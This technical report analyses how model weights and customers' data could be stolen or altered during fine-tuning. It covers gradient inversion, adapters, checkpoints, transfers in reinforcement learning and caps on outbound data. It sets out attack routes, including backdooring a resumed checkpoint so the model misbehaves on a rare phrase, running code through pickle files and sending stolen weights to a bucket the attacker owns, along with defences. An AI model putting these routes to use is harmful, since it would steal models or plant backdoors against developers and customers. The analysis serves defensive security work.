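All these attacks require the gradients, the model's architecture and its current weights. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), which proposes a defence, also assumes that the attacker has all three. Kalikman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the number and length of the sequences as well. An attacker who has compromised the training host can get all of this, provided that they read the gradients before the software overwrites them.

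Customer jobs also tend to use small batches, which make inversion easier. A batch of two 500-token examples contains 1,000 tokens, well below the hidden dimension of Llama 2 7B. Developers training a model from scratch usually use batches with far more tokens than any hidden dimension.

A thief who controls the host does not need gradient inversion, because the training examples are already on the host. The forward pass cannot run without them, and copying the training file is easier than reconstructing it batch by batch.

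Gradients matter when someone can see them but not the data. One possible case is an eavesdropper on the network between nodes, where accelerators exchange gradients to average them. Under third-stage sharding the same links carry the 16-bit weights, so a tap on unencrypted traffic could collect both. Averaging makes it harder to recover the data, though, because it mixes in tokens from every accelerator's share of the batch. Another case is someone reading gradients left on a disk or in memory that the provider failed to clear after deleting the training file.

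The danger is also limited because an attacker needs the current weights to exploit the gradients. If the base weights are closed, the attacker must steal them from the developer before using gradients to recover the customer's data. If the base model is public, its weights closely match the current ones early in the job, so the gradients might be enough on their own.

### Training data in moments and checkpoints

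Gradients last for one step, while moments persist and may end up in storage. A thief can turn Adam's first equation round to get a gradient back:

*g* = (*m*(new) − 0.9 × *m*(old)) / 0.1

In the worked example this gives (0.028 − 0.018) / 0.1 = 0.1, the gradient of the second step. Anyone with two consecutive snapshots of *m* can therefore compute the gradient, apart from rounding error, and apply the attacks above to it. After the first step, one snapshot is enough, because *m* is then a tenth of the gradient.

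A single snapshot from later in the run mixes tokens from many batches. If each step processes 200 tokens, 20 steps add 4,000, which is close to Llama 2 7B's hidden dimension of 4,096, and a gradient from 20 steps ago still has 12% of its original influence on *m*. The subspace test would therefore work only for very short examples, if at all. The second moment is even less promising, because squaring removes the signs and the columns are no longer sums of token vectors. These conclusions are deduced from the equations and seem to be untested, as there appears to be no published attack that reconstructs text from Adam's moments.

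The closest evidence on what the difference between two checkpoints reveals comes from FedAvg, a version of federated learning in which each participant trains for several steps and sends only the resulting change in the weights. *DAGER* tested its attack in this setting on GPT-2, with 16 short film-review sentences processed four at a time in ten passes, for 40 steps in total. The attack scored 95.4, but 84.2 when the learning rate was five times higher. Li and Li report 95.3 with the same learning rate, number of passes and mini-batch size as in the first test.

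These results may not carry over to a customer job. FedAvg uses plain SGD, so the change in the weights is a sum of gradients multiplied by the learning rate. Adam divides each parameter's update by its own √*v̂*, so the change no longer has the same algebraic relation to the token vectors. After one Adam step, every weight with a non-zero gradient has moved by almost the same amount, so the change reveals only the signs of the gradients. Microsoft's checkpoints are also an epoch apart, which is often hundreds of steps.

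Membership inference is the more modest task of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. For a hospital's model, that alone could reveal that someone was a patient. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that the best possible attack needs the weights when a model was trained by stochastic gradient descent, the simple update applied to random batches. Earlier work had claimed that an attacker who sees only the model's outputs could do just as well. Stolen fine-tuned weights can therefore put the customer's data at risk even without gradients. A thief who also had the moments might do better, but no membership attack that uses optimizer state appears to have been published either.

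### Using the second moment to find important parameters

The second moment resembles the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter. In practice, the Fisher information is usually calculated by taking a few hundred or a few thousand training examples and averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

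Kingma and Ba (2014) described *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, as an approximation of the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, but did not test the claim. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested it. The Fisher estimate squares each example's gradient and then averages, while Adam averages over the batch first and then squares. Two examples in a batch with gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 therefore contribute an average of 0.09 to the Fisher estimate and nothing to *v*. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different. Li and colleagues say this history covers about 10,000 steps for the usual setting, but their own definition gives about 1,000.

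Even so, the substitute worked about as well as the ordinary Fisher estimate in six settings and better than methods that use no Fisher information. The settings cover five uses, most of which could help someone who has also stolen the fine-tuned weights:

- **Merging models.** The thief averages two models and gives more influence to whichever model depends more on a parameter. If a weight is 0.5 in the stolen model with an importance of 3, and 0.1 in the thief's own model with an importance of 1, the merged weight is 0.4 instead of 0.3.
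- **Removing weights.** Deleting the least important weights leaves a smaller model to smuggle out.
- **Further training.** The thief can update only selected weights, or protect the important ones so that the model keeps its old skills while it learns new ones.
- **Comparing tasks.** If the thief has second moments from jobs on known tasks, a comparison might show what kind of work the customer's model does.

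The first three save the thief some computation but reveal no secret, because anyone with the stolen weights and some suitable text can estimate the Fisher information. Only the comparison of tasks could reveal something about the customer, and Li and colleagues studied it as a way to measure similarity, not as an attack. In a fine-tuning job, *v* starts from zero and is built up from gradients on the customer's examples, so it reflects which parameters matter for the customer's task and only indirectly what the developer taught the model.

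### Which secret each quantity endangers

| Quantity | Developer's base weights | Customer's fine-tuned weights | Customer's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No demonstrated route | One step's direction of change | Text from small batches, if the thief has the current weights |
| First moment, *m* | No demonstrated route | Recoverable with *v* from every step, if the base weights are known | Gradients from consecutive snapshots; no published attack |
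| Second moment, *v* | No demonstrated route | Which parameters matter most | Perhaps the type of task; no published attack |

The 10 bytes per parameter that hold gradients and moments therefore add almost no support for the second premise when the base weights are closed. Stealing them can add to the customer's losses, mainly when the thief cannot reach the training file, but a thief who wants the developer's model can ignore them and take the 2-byte working copy of the weights.

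## Adapters: fine-tuning with the base weights frozen

A job that trains an adapter needs the sixteen bytes per parameter only for the adapter. For the base weights, it needs roughly as much memory as a serving host does, which weakens the first premise.

### How an adapter works

Low-rank adaptation comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who suspected that fine-tuning changes a model in a much simpler way than the size of its weight matrices suggests. Their method leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The layer then computes with

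*W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*.

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. Here *r* is the rank of the adapter, and the constant *α* sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

Multiplying a column of three numbers by a row of three gives a matrix with nine entries, so six numbers determine nine. The reduction is much greater for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 65,536 entries each, so the job trains 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the original number. The low rank restricts what the job can learn, because every row of *BA* is a mixture of the 16 rows of *A*.

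*A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so *BA* is zero and training begins from the unchanged base model. Dividing by *r* lets users change the rank without retuning the learning rate.

After training, the provider can store the adapter separately or merge it into the base weights by adding (*α*/*r*) × *BA* to *W* and saving the sum. A merged model runs as fast as the base model, but its file is just as large, and anyone who steals it gets a complete model. An unmerged adapter contains only the customer's changes and is unusable without the base weights.

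### What the training host still holds

The base weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB in 16 bits. An adapter with 40 million parameters adds 0.64 GB at sixteen bytes per parameter, so the total is 16.64 GB, compared with 128 GB for full-parameter training. Hu and colleagues report that their method cut the training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, the size of the model's weights alone at 2 bytes each.

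The adapter's share grows with its rank. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) gives the number of trained parameters at several ranks for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table converts those counts into memory, assuming the model has exactly 8 billion parameters and leaving out activations.

| Set-up | Trained parameters | Frozen base weights | State of trained parameters | Total |
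|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 2.7 million | 16 GB | 0.04 GB | 16.0 GB |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 43.6 million | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 174 million | 16 GB | 2.8 GB | 18.8 GB |
| Adapter, rank 256 | 696 million | 16 GB | 11.1 GB | 27.1 GB |
| Adapter, rank 16, base weights in 4 bits | 43.6 million | 4 GB | 0.7 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Full-parameter | 8 billion | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |

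Adapters are larger on mixture-of-experts models if every expert block gets its own. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained rank-64 adapters with about 2.6 billion parameters on a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapters' state would take up about 42 GB beside 61 GB of base weights, and all 42 GB would be specific to the customer's model.

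The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, but each training step still reads them twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) divides the work for one square weight matrix, *W*, into three multiplications that take equal compute. The forward pass multiplies *W* by the layer's input. The backward pass multiplies the transpose of *W* by the error signal from the layer above to produce the signal for the layer below. In full-parameter training, a third multiplication computes the gradient for *W*. An adapter job omits the third because *W* doesn't change, but it still needs the second because the error signal must pass through *W* to reach the adapters in earlier layers. For the matrix above at rank 16, the work per token falls from 50.3 million multiplications to 33.9 million.

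Smaller gradients also reveal less of the customer's text. The gradient for *A* has only *r* rows, each a weighted sum of the token vectors in the batch. The subspace test in *DAGER* needs at least as many independent sums as there are tokens, so at rank 16 it could handle at most 16 tokens. This limit follows from the equations and is consistent with the successful attack on adapter gradients, which used a large adapter.

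Activations do not shrink in the same way. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) measured memory use for a 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit base weights, processing one sequence at a time. The base weights took up 5,048 MB and the adapter's weights 26 MB. The gradients of the layers' inputs, which the backward pass needs, took up 567 MB, or 18 MB per sequence when the software recomputed activations. The memory for these gradients grows with the batch size.

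### Base weights held in 4 bits

To fine-tune large models on a single accelerator, Dettmers and colleagues rounded the frozen weights, which take up most of the memory in an adapter job. Rounding frozen weights is safer than rounding trained ones because they receive no small updates that rounding could erase. The method divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest value and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, which are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each time the job uses a layer, it converts that layer's weights back to bf16 and computes in 16 bits. The adapter stays in bf16.

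For a model with 65 billion parameters, this cut the memory for fine-tuning from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB. Rounding the scale factors as well reduces their overhead from half a bit per weight to about an eighth of a bit.

A training host of this kind holds a less precise copy of the base model than a 16-bit serving host does. Converting a weight back to bf16 doesn't recover the digits lost to rounding, so a thief who reads the memory gets a 4-bit model's precision whether they take the 4-bit weights or the converted ones. *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models* (2024), however, also describes a type of low-bit method that keeps the full-precision base weights in storage during fine-tuning.

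Three years later, 4-bit storage is still optional, and Kazakov and Javat ran all their adapters in bf16. But adapters do weaken the exception described earlier, in which a provider fine-tunes a model such as DeepSeek-V4 from weights more precise than those it serves. The finished adapter will run on the rounded weights, so there is little reason to train it on more precise ones.

### The first premise, and the reply to it

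In an adapter job, the training host holds little more weight material than a serving host does. It holds one copy of the base weights at about the precision used for serving. Everything else belongs to the customer: the adapter, its gradients and optimizer moments, the activations and the training examples. Thinking Machines say that an adapter job fits on a set of accelerators "only slightly larger" than the set needed to generate text, whereas full-parameter training usually takes about ten times as many as generating text.

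But a thief who wants the developer's model doesn't need the extra material. In the example above, 16 of the 16.64 GB are base weights, complete and ready to run. Spreading them over several accelerators doesn't necessarily protect them. According to *ALTO* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the standard way to train an adapter on several accelerators is to shard everything, including the frozen weights. As with third-stage sharding in full-parameter training, every accelerator then receives every layer during each pass. Because frozen weights don't change during a job, a thief could copy different layers at different times and still assemble an exact copy of the base model.

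All of this is also true of a serving host, so adapters put a training host on par with a serving host but don't make it safer than one. If adapter jobs expose base weights more than serving does, the cause must be how the job moves the weights or who else uses the machine.

### Which providers say they use adapters

Microsoft states in a guide covering closed models such as GPT-4.1 that Foundry uses LoRA. The statement is general, but it is the most useful disclosure here because it concerns closed weights on a cloud company's machines.

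The April 2026 version of Thinking Machines' *What is Tinker?* describes the service as offering LoRA, "not full fine-tuning", and lists full fine-tuning among the features the company expects to add. Tinker works with open-weight models and lets customers download the trained weights, so the only secrets on its hosts belong to its customers.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers full-rank and LoRA versions of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for its Nova models, according to *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*. It also offers continued pre-training, in which the model keeps learning from large amounts of plain text. Amazon does not publish the Nova weights, so a full-rank Nova job puts the complete training state of a closed model on machines that run a customer's work. The first premise applies in full to such a job.

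How OpenAI and Google fine-tune customers' models is less clear. Zuo and colleagues write that Azure OpenAI, Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI all offer managed LoRA fine-tuning, but their account is second-hand, and the services may offer other methods too. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service, and OpenAI may train differently on its own platform, so Microsoft's statement doesn't show what OpenAI does there.

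### When an adapter is good enough

Providers need the larger training state less often if adapters work as well as full-parameter fine-tuning. The best-known evidence that they do is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines, whose own training service offers only adapters. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and with full-parameter fine-tuning, and searched for the best learning rate in every case. On two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, the loss fell at nearly the same rate with high-rank adapters as with full-parameter fine-tuning. With low-rank adapters, it fell at a similar rate at first and then more slowly, apparently because the adapters had run out of capacity.

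To match full-parameter training, an adapter must cover all the layers, in particular the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the parameters. An adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the feed-forward blocks alone, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. The learning rate must also be about ten times higher than for full-parameter training. Large batches hurt adapters more than they hurt full-parameter training, and a higher rank did not help.

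A rough calculation suggests that an adapter has ample capacity for a typical customer's dataset. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and they estimate that ordinary text contains about 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, an adapter with 40 million parameters can hold 80 million bits, while a file of 1,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains about 500,000 bits. Both rates are loose, since the 2-bit figure comes from synthetic data and the 1-bit figure overstates what a model has to memorise, but the margin is a factor of 160.

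Later tests on small datasets mostly agree. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a code repository, reports that adapters matched full-parameter training of Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a model-hosting company, ran the tests closest to real customer jobs. They trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples from each. Full-parameter training matched or beat the rank-64 adapter's loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapter achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full-parameter training. Ranks above 64 added almost nothing. The examples were unusually clean, because a model had revised each one until it passed the customer's test.

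Some reported gaps between adapters and full-parameter training come from poor tuning. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two models with 400 million parameters to recognise unsafe prompts, using about 29,000 examples and up to 15 runs per setting. At conventional learning rates, full-parameter training led by 2 to 3 percentage points. On one model, the lead disappeared when the team chose both learning rates by the same search. They did not run this check on the other model. They also review older comparisons that found gaps of similar size, including an average of 1.96 points over more than 100 tasks. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found an average difference of only 0.04 points, but the two methods agreed on whether training helped or hurt in only about 67% of cases.

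Tuning the training settings also adds security risk. Zuo and colleagues trained adapters for two models on school mathematics problems, using many combinations of settings. The best combinations scored 42.8% and 73.9%, while the median scores were 4% and 31%. A customer who wants a good adapter may therefore run dozens of jobs, and the base weights are on a training host during each one.

Adapters clearly fall short on large datasets. For *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with worked solutions. Full-parameter training scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and a rank-32 adapter trailed it by 13%. The capacity estimate predicts a shortfall. If each solution runs to 3,000 tokens, the dataset contains 1.2 billion bits, and an adapter of that size holds about 170 million. Large batches probably also contributed.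 A further round of training, in which a stronger model graded the model's own answers token by token, narrowed the gap to 6%.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full-parameter training on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one test and about 20 billion tokens of continued pre-training in another. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full-parameter training in both tests. Rank 256 closed the gap for the prompt-response pairs but not for continued pre-training.

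Reinforcement learning should need much less capacity, because each attempt at a problem reveals little more than whether the answer was right or wrong. Thinking Machines estimate that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits of information. In their mathematics tests, a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, with 3 million parameters, matched full-parameter training. *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on its failed attempts, reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full-parameter training on AIME'24.

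Two results from 2026 complicate this. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models with rewards from AI judges that scored answers against a list of criteria. With full-parameter training, better judging raised the final score from 0.296 to 0.317 and then to 0.330. With a rank-32 adapter, the score was 0.295 every time, so the adapter may have been unable to learn from the better rewards. Kazakov and Javat found a different problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics. Adapters of rank 1 to 32 scored between 76% and 79%, but rank 64 scored 73.1% and rank 128 only 4.7%. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse with the same base model, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to batch size, the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule. Since the small adapters worked, their result is more a reason to avoid very large adapters than a reason to choose full-parameter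 training.

For jobs with hundreds or thousands of examples, the size Microsoft's guide addresses, a well-tuned adapter should match or nearly match full-parameter training. Full-parameter training mainly benefits customers with hundreds of thousands of long examples or billions of tokens of their own text, and Amazon's continued pre-training of Nova is meant for the second group. There are probably few such customers, but their jobs run far longer than a typical one, so the full training state of a closed model may stay on a host for days at a time.

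## Checkpoints and weight transfers during training

A job that runs for days will probably be interrupted, so it periodically saves its state to storage. The third premise is that these saves expose the weights by putting complete copies in more places and making large transfers look normal. How true this is depends on what a save contains and where it goes.

### Resumable and deployable checkpoints

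A resumable checkpoint contains everything a job needs to continue exactly where it stopped. With Adam, that means the master weights and both moments, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, plus a few small items such as the step number and the job's place in the training data. The job doesn't save gradients because the next step computes new ones, and it doesn't save the working copy of the weights because it can recreate it by rounding the master weights. A deployable checkpoint contains only what a serving host needs.

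In an adapter job both kinds are small. The base weights do not change, so the checkpoint only has to record which base model the adapter belongs to. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B has about 207 million parameters, which gives these sizes:

| Checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resumable, full-parameter | 32-bit master weights, two moments | 840 GB |
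| Deployable, full-parameter | 16-bit weights | 140 GB |
| Deployable, full-parameter, rounded | 4-bit weights | 35 GB |
| Resumable, adapter | 32-bit adapter, two moments | 2.5 GB |
| Deployable, adapter | 16-bit adapter | 0.4 GB |

Saving a checkpoint undoes much of the protection that sharding gives. Each accelerator usually writes its part of the state to a separate file, but all the files go to the same storage. A thief who can read a resumable checkpoint there gets all the 32-bit master weights, which a thief on a single accelerator could not assemble. The thief can also reduce the 840 GB checkpoint to 35 GB by dropping the optimizer moments, which make up two thirds of it and add little to stolen weights, and rounding the weights to 4 bits.

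### When and why jobs save

Long jobs save mainly because machines fail. Suppose that each save holds up training for *C* minutes, that a machine in the job fails every *M* minutes on average, and that the job saves every *T* minutes. Saving then costs a fraction *C*/*T* of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs another *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

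*T* = √(2*CM*).

If a save takes one minute and a failure occurs every ten days (invented figures), the best interval between saves is about 170 minutes. A week-long full-parameter training job would then save 59 times and write about 50 TB. The job would normally delete old saves as it ran, so storage might hold only two or three at once, but all 50 TB would have crossed the network.

Some customer jobs run that long. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, a guide to training Nova models on Amazon's cluster service, gives a rate of about 400 million tokens per node per day for continued pre-training of Nova 2 Lite. At that rate, training on 10 billion tokens would take about six days on four nodes, the minimum. A typical fine-tuning job takes minutes to hours, so it would finish before its first save was due, and the provider could rerun it if it failed.

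Short jobs save checkpoints for other reasons. A provider may take a machine back for more urgent work, as Microsoft does on its cheapest tier, and the job then needs a resumable checkpoint to continue later, perhaps on a different node. Customers also want a copy from the end of each epoch, because a model trained for too long starts to memorise its examples and an earlier version may work better. On Foundry, customers can pause a running job on an OpenAI model. Microsoft then runs safety evaluations and creates a deployable checkpoint, and the customer can use that version or resume the job.

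Training hosts also load the base weights from storage at the start of every job, as a serving host does when it starts up. A serving host may then run for weeks, but a training host running one-hour jobs back to back could load 140 GB 24 times a day unless the provider keeps the base weights on the machine between jobs.

### The route from accelerator to storage

To save the 840 GB state of a job on two nodes with eight accelerators each, the training program first copies each accelerator's 52.5 GB part into its node's main memory. Training can then continue while a background process sends the copy over the network to a shared file system or to object storage, a service that keeps files in containers called buckets. Once the last file arrives, the program marks the checkpoint as complete.

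| Stage | What is there | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 52.5 GB on each accelerator | The training program and anyone who controls the node | The same |
| Host memory | 420 GB on each node | The node's operating system and its administrators | The same |
| Network | Files in transit | Anyone who can tap the link, if the traffic is unencrypted | Anyone who can intercept the traffic, if the receiver does not authenticate it |
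| Storage | The whole checkpoint, until someone deletes it | Any account with read permission, and the storage administrators | Any account with write permission, and the storage administrators |

The last stage differs most from the others because access depends on permissions rather than control of a machine. An attacker with a stolen password or access key may be able to read the checkpoint remotely after the job has ended. Encrypting the stored files helps against someone who removes a disk, but not against someone using a stolen key with read permission, because the storage service decrypts the files for any authorised account.

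A serving host only needs to read weights, but a training host must also write them. A provider can limit each job's storage access so that the job can create new files but not overwrite old ones or read another job's files. An intruder on the training host could still copy the weights in memory, but could not use the host's storage access to collect previous customers' models.

### Weight transfers in reinforcement learning

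In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so it has to keep generating new ones throughout the job. Large jobs usually divide the work between a trainer, which updates the weights, and separate machines that generate text. The generating machines answer a batch of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the trainer computes an update. The trainer then sends the new weights to the generating machines, so the next answers come from the updated model.

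In full-parameter training of a 70-billion-parameter model, each update sends 140 GB to every copy of the model that generates text. With an update every five minutes (again an invented figure), each copy receives about 40 TB per day, far more than the job writes in checkpoints.

The transfers can be much smaller if the trainer sends only the 16-bit values that changed, which in Miahi and Belilovsky's system are about 1% at each step. If the same share held at 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of their largest model, each update would contain 700 million values. At 2 bytes per value and up to 4 bytes for its position, each update would be at most 4.2 GB. An adapter job needs to send only the adapter, which is 0.4 GB.

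These methods also change what an eavesdropper on the link can learn. One full transfer contains the complete model. A transfer of changed values contains about 1% of it. An eavesdropper who intercepted many of these transfers would collect more, but would never see a weight that didn't change. Adapter updates contain no base weights.

Shrinking the transfers doesn't protect the machines that generate samples. Each group of these machines holds a complete copy of the model, as a serving node does, so a reinforcement-learning job exposes the base weights in at least two places at once.

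Reinforcement learning also sends text out of the training system. AWS lets customers run their own reward functions in their own part of its cloud, so the model's answers must be sent there for scoring. In multi-turn training, the model learns from whole sequences of actions, and the example in AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* connects the job to an agent that the customer operates. An attacker who controlled the machines generating this text could try to hide pieces of the weights in it, as they could on a serving host.

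### Why a cap on outbound data is harder to set

Because model weights are large, a cap on outbound data can slow their theft. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this idea, which comes from an earlier proposal by Ryan Greenblatt. If the only wire out of a machine carries at most 100 GB a day, an attacker can't remove more than that in a day, even with complete control of the machine. But the cap must leave room for the answers that customers have paid for.

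On a single serving node, that allowance is small. A node that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends about 3.5 GB a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need about 40 days to remove 140 GB of 16-bit weights, or about 10 days to remove a 4-bit copy. This traffic is still 360 times RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, so a busy serving node could not work under that limit.

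A cap on a whole company's traffic delays a thief much less. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB, so the cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. One estimate in the post's discussion is 1 to 10 TB for both figures, counting the text for each data centre separately. These are outsiders' guesses, but they show why a cap works better when it applies to a few machines at a time.

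The post suggests compressing the text before it leaves, so that the provider can lower the cap. Based on Thinking Machines' estimate of about 1 bit of information per token, perfect compression would shrink the 3.5 GB a day to roughly 0.1 GB, and stealing the 140 GB copy would take about three and a half years. Real compression would achieve less, but weights are much harder to compress than text, so a thief would gain little by compressing them.

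A training host has no comparable margin. One 840 GB save equals about 240 days of the serving node's traffic. To finish it in a minute, the provider has to allow 14 GB a second, which is fast enough for a thief to send out a 35 GB 4-bit copy of the model in under three seconds. The copy would also be hard to detect with an alarm based on volume, because it adds only 4% to the save. Compression doesn't solve this, since the legitimate traffic is the same kind of data that the thief wants.

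The usual reply is that saves always go to the same place, so a provider can allow large transfers to its own checkpoint storage and strictly cap transfers to every other destination. In supervised fine-tuning, that cap can be far lower than on a serving node, because the job has little else to send. Microsoft gives the customer a results file with one row of seven values per training step. For the example job of 500 steps per epoch, that is about 50 kilobytes, which would fit even under RAND's limit. By this measure, a supervised fine-tuning job is easier to confine than serving, provided the restriction on destinations holds.

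That restriction has to check which account owns the destination bucket. Many customers of a cloud company use the same object-storage service, so a rule that allowed all traffic to the service would let an attacker send weights to their own bucket. The checkpoint storage also needs its own cap and access controls, because a thief who cannot get the weights out of the training host may find it easier to take them from storage.

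The third premise therefore applies mainly to full-parameter jobs. An adapter job's resumable checkpoint equals only about 17 hours of the serving node's traffic and contains none of the base weights. But a cap set to protect the base model gives the customer little protection, because someone could send out a 0.4 GB adapter within three hours at the serving node's rate. The developer's training code is even smaller, and RAND notes that secrets about methods can leak through very low-capacity channels, even a conversation or a visible screen.

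### What Anthropic says about its outbound limits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its limits on outbound data in several documents. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the company's name for a stronger set of safeguards, with more than 100 security controls. The announcement called the limits "preliminary" and said they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove weights undetected.

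In the full report behind that announcement, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its other controls. It said that setting them had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to threats. Anthropic also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the limits among its notable controls. Anthropic claims they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but not impossible. A separate control stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. A training host needs this restriction by destination. The programme as a whole aims to stop most non-state attackers, and Anthropic says it does not cover the most capable states or insiders with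 access to systems that process weights.

These controls may not apply to the models that customers fine-tune. The same report presents its weight-security programme as protection for ASL-3 models. It also says that Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the most capable base for models fine-tuned by Anthropic or its customers, does not require ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's later work on isolated networks suggests that serving is easier to isolate than training. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company was sceptical in May 2026 that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though without the corresponding physical security. It now plans to move serving systems into isolated environments in the near future, but the update mentions no such plan for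 training.

### Altered checkpoints

A job reads checkpoints as well as writing them, so an attacker who can change a saved file can affect whatever loads it. Suppose a provider interrupts a job after its first epoch, and someone alters the saved weights before it resumes. The job then continues from the altered weights. A small change that makes the model misbehave only on a rare phrase might not visibly affect the loss. The customer would then deploy an altered model that the provider's own service had trained and delivered.

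An attacker who can modify a checkpoint can harm the customer by changing its numbers, but some file formats also let the attacker steal the base weights. PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, has traditionally saved checkpoints in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can call almost any Python function. An attacker can therefore add a command that runs as soon as the job loads the file. The command runs with all the training program's permissions, which on a training host include reading the base weights. Even an adapter checkpoint, which contains none of the base weights, could give an attacker access to them.

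Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only a limited set of object types. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 (CVE-2025-32434) and fixed in 2.6 allowed a crafted file to run code even with the option on. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. It suits deployable checkpoints, but resumable ones often contain other program objects, such as the state of the random-number generators, so developers have more reason to keep using pickle for them.

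A provider can detect altered files by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signing it with a key kept outside the storage system. The job checks the signed fingerprint before it loads the file. This does not work if the attacker already controls the training host, because the host would sign whatever the attacker wrote.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the concern that very sophisticated attackers might modify the company's models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve other ends. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts theft or malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from one specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing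 all its internal token traffic, which has so far caught one harmless fault.

That kind of check compares the weights with a fixed reference version. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes the weights at every step, so the provider can run the check only before the job starts and after the provider has recorded the resulting weights. In an adapter job, the base weights stay fixed, so the provider can check them at any time and only the adapter can't be checked this way during training.

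### Two ways to keep customers' checkpoints

Amazon owns the Nova models and runs the machines, and its storage rules prevent customers from accessing the checkpoint files. Nova jobs on HyperPod save their checkpoints in a bucket that AWS manages. AWS also manages the encryption keys and does not currently let customers use their own. Customers can evaluate the saved model or run it on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

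This matters most for full-rank jobs, whose checkpoints contain a complete Nova model. If these checkpoints went to a bucket the customer controlled, anyone who broke into the customer's account could download the model. The disadvantage for customers is that the same file contains their fine-tuned weights, and they depend on AWS to restrict access and delete the data. If the file were encrypted with their own key, they could make it unreadable by withdrawing the key.

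With an AWS Restricted Model Package, the customer receives an identifier for the trained model, sets rules about who may use it and can evaluate it, but cannot download, export or view its files. With an ordinary package on the same platform, customers can open the checkpoint files directly. Only AWS's own service can create a restricted package, and it currently does so for multi-turn reinforcement learning.

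AWS also plans to let customers start a new training job from a restricted package, a feature it still listed in September 2026 as planned for the third quarter. AWS says the customer's training code will receive the files as if it had loaded them from ordinary storage. The rule against downloading would then no longer be enough, because any program that can read the weights can also copy them. The weights would be safe only if customers could not run arbitrary code alongside the training program, or if AWS controlled everything that code could send out.

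Files in Foundry are mostly smaller because Microsoft uses LoRA. Each of the three deployable checkpoints it keeps from a job probably consists of an adapter and a reference to the base model. Three rank-16 adapters for a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.2 GB, compared with 420 GB for three complete 16-bit models.

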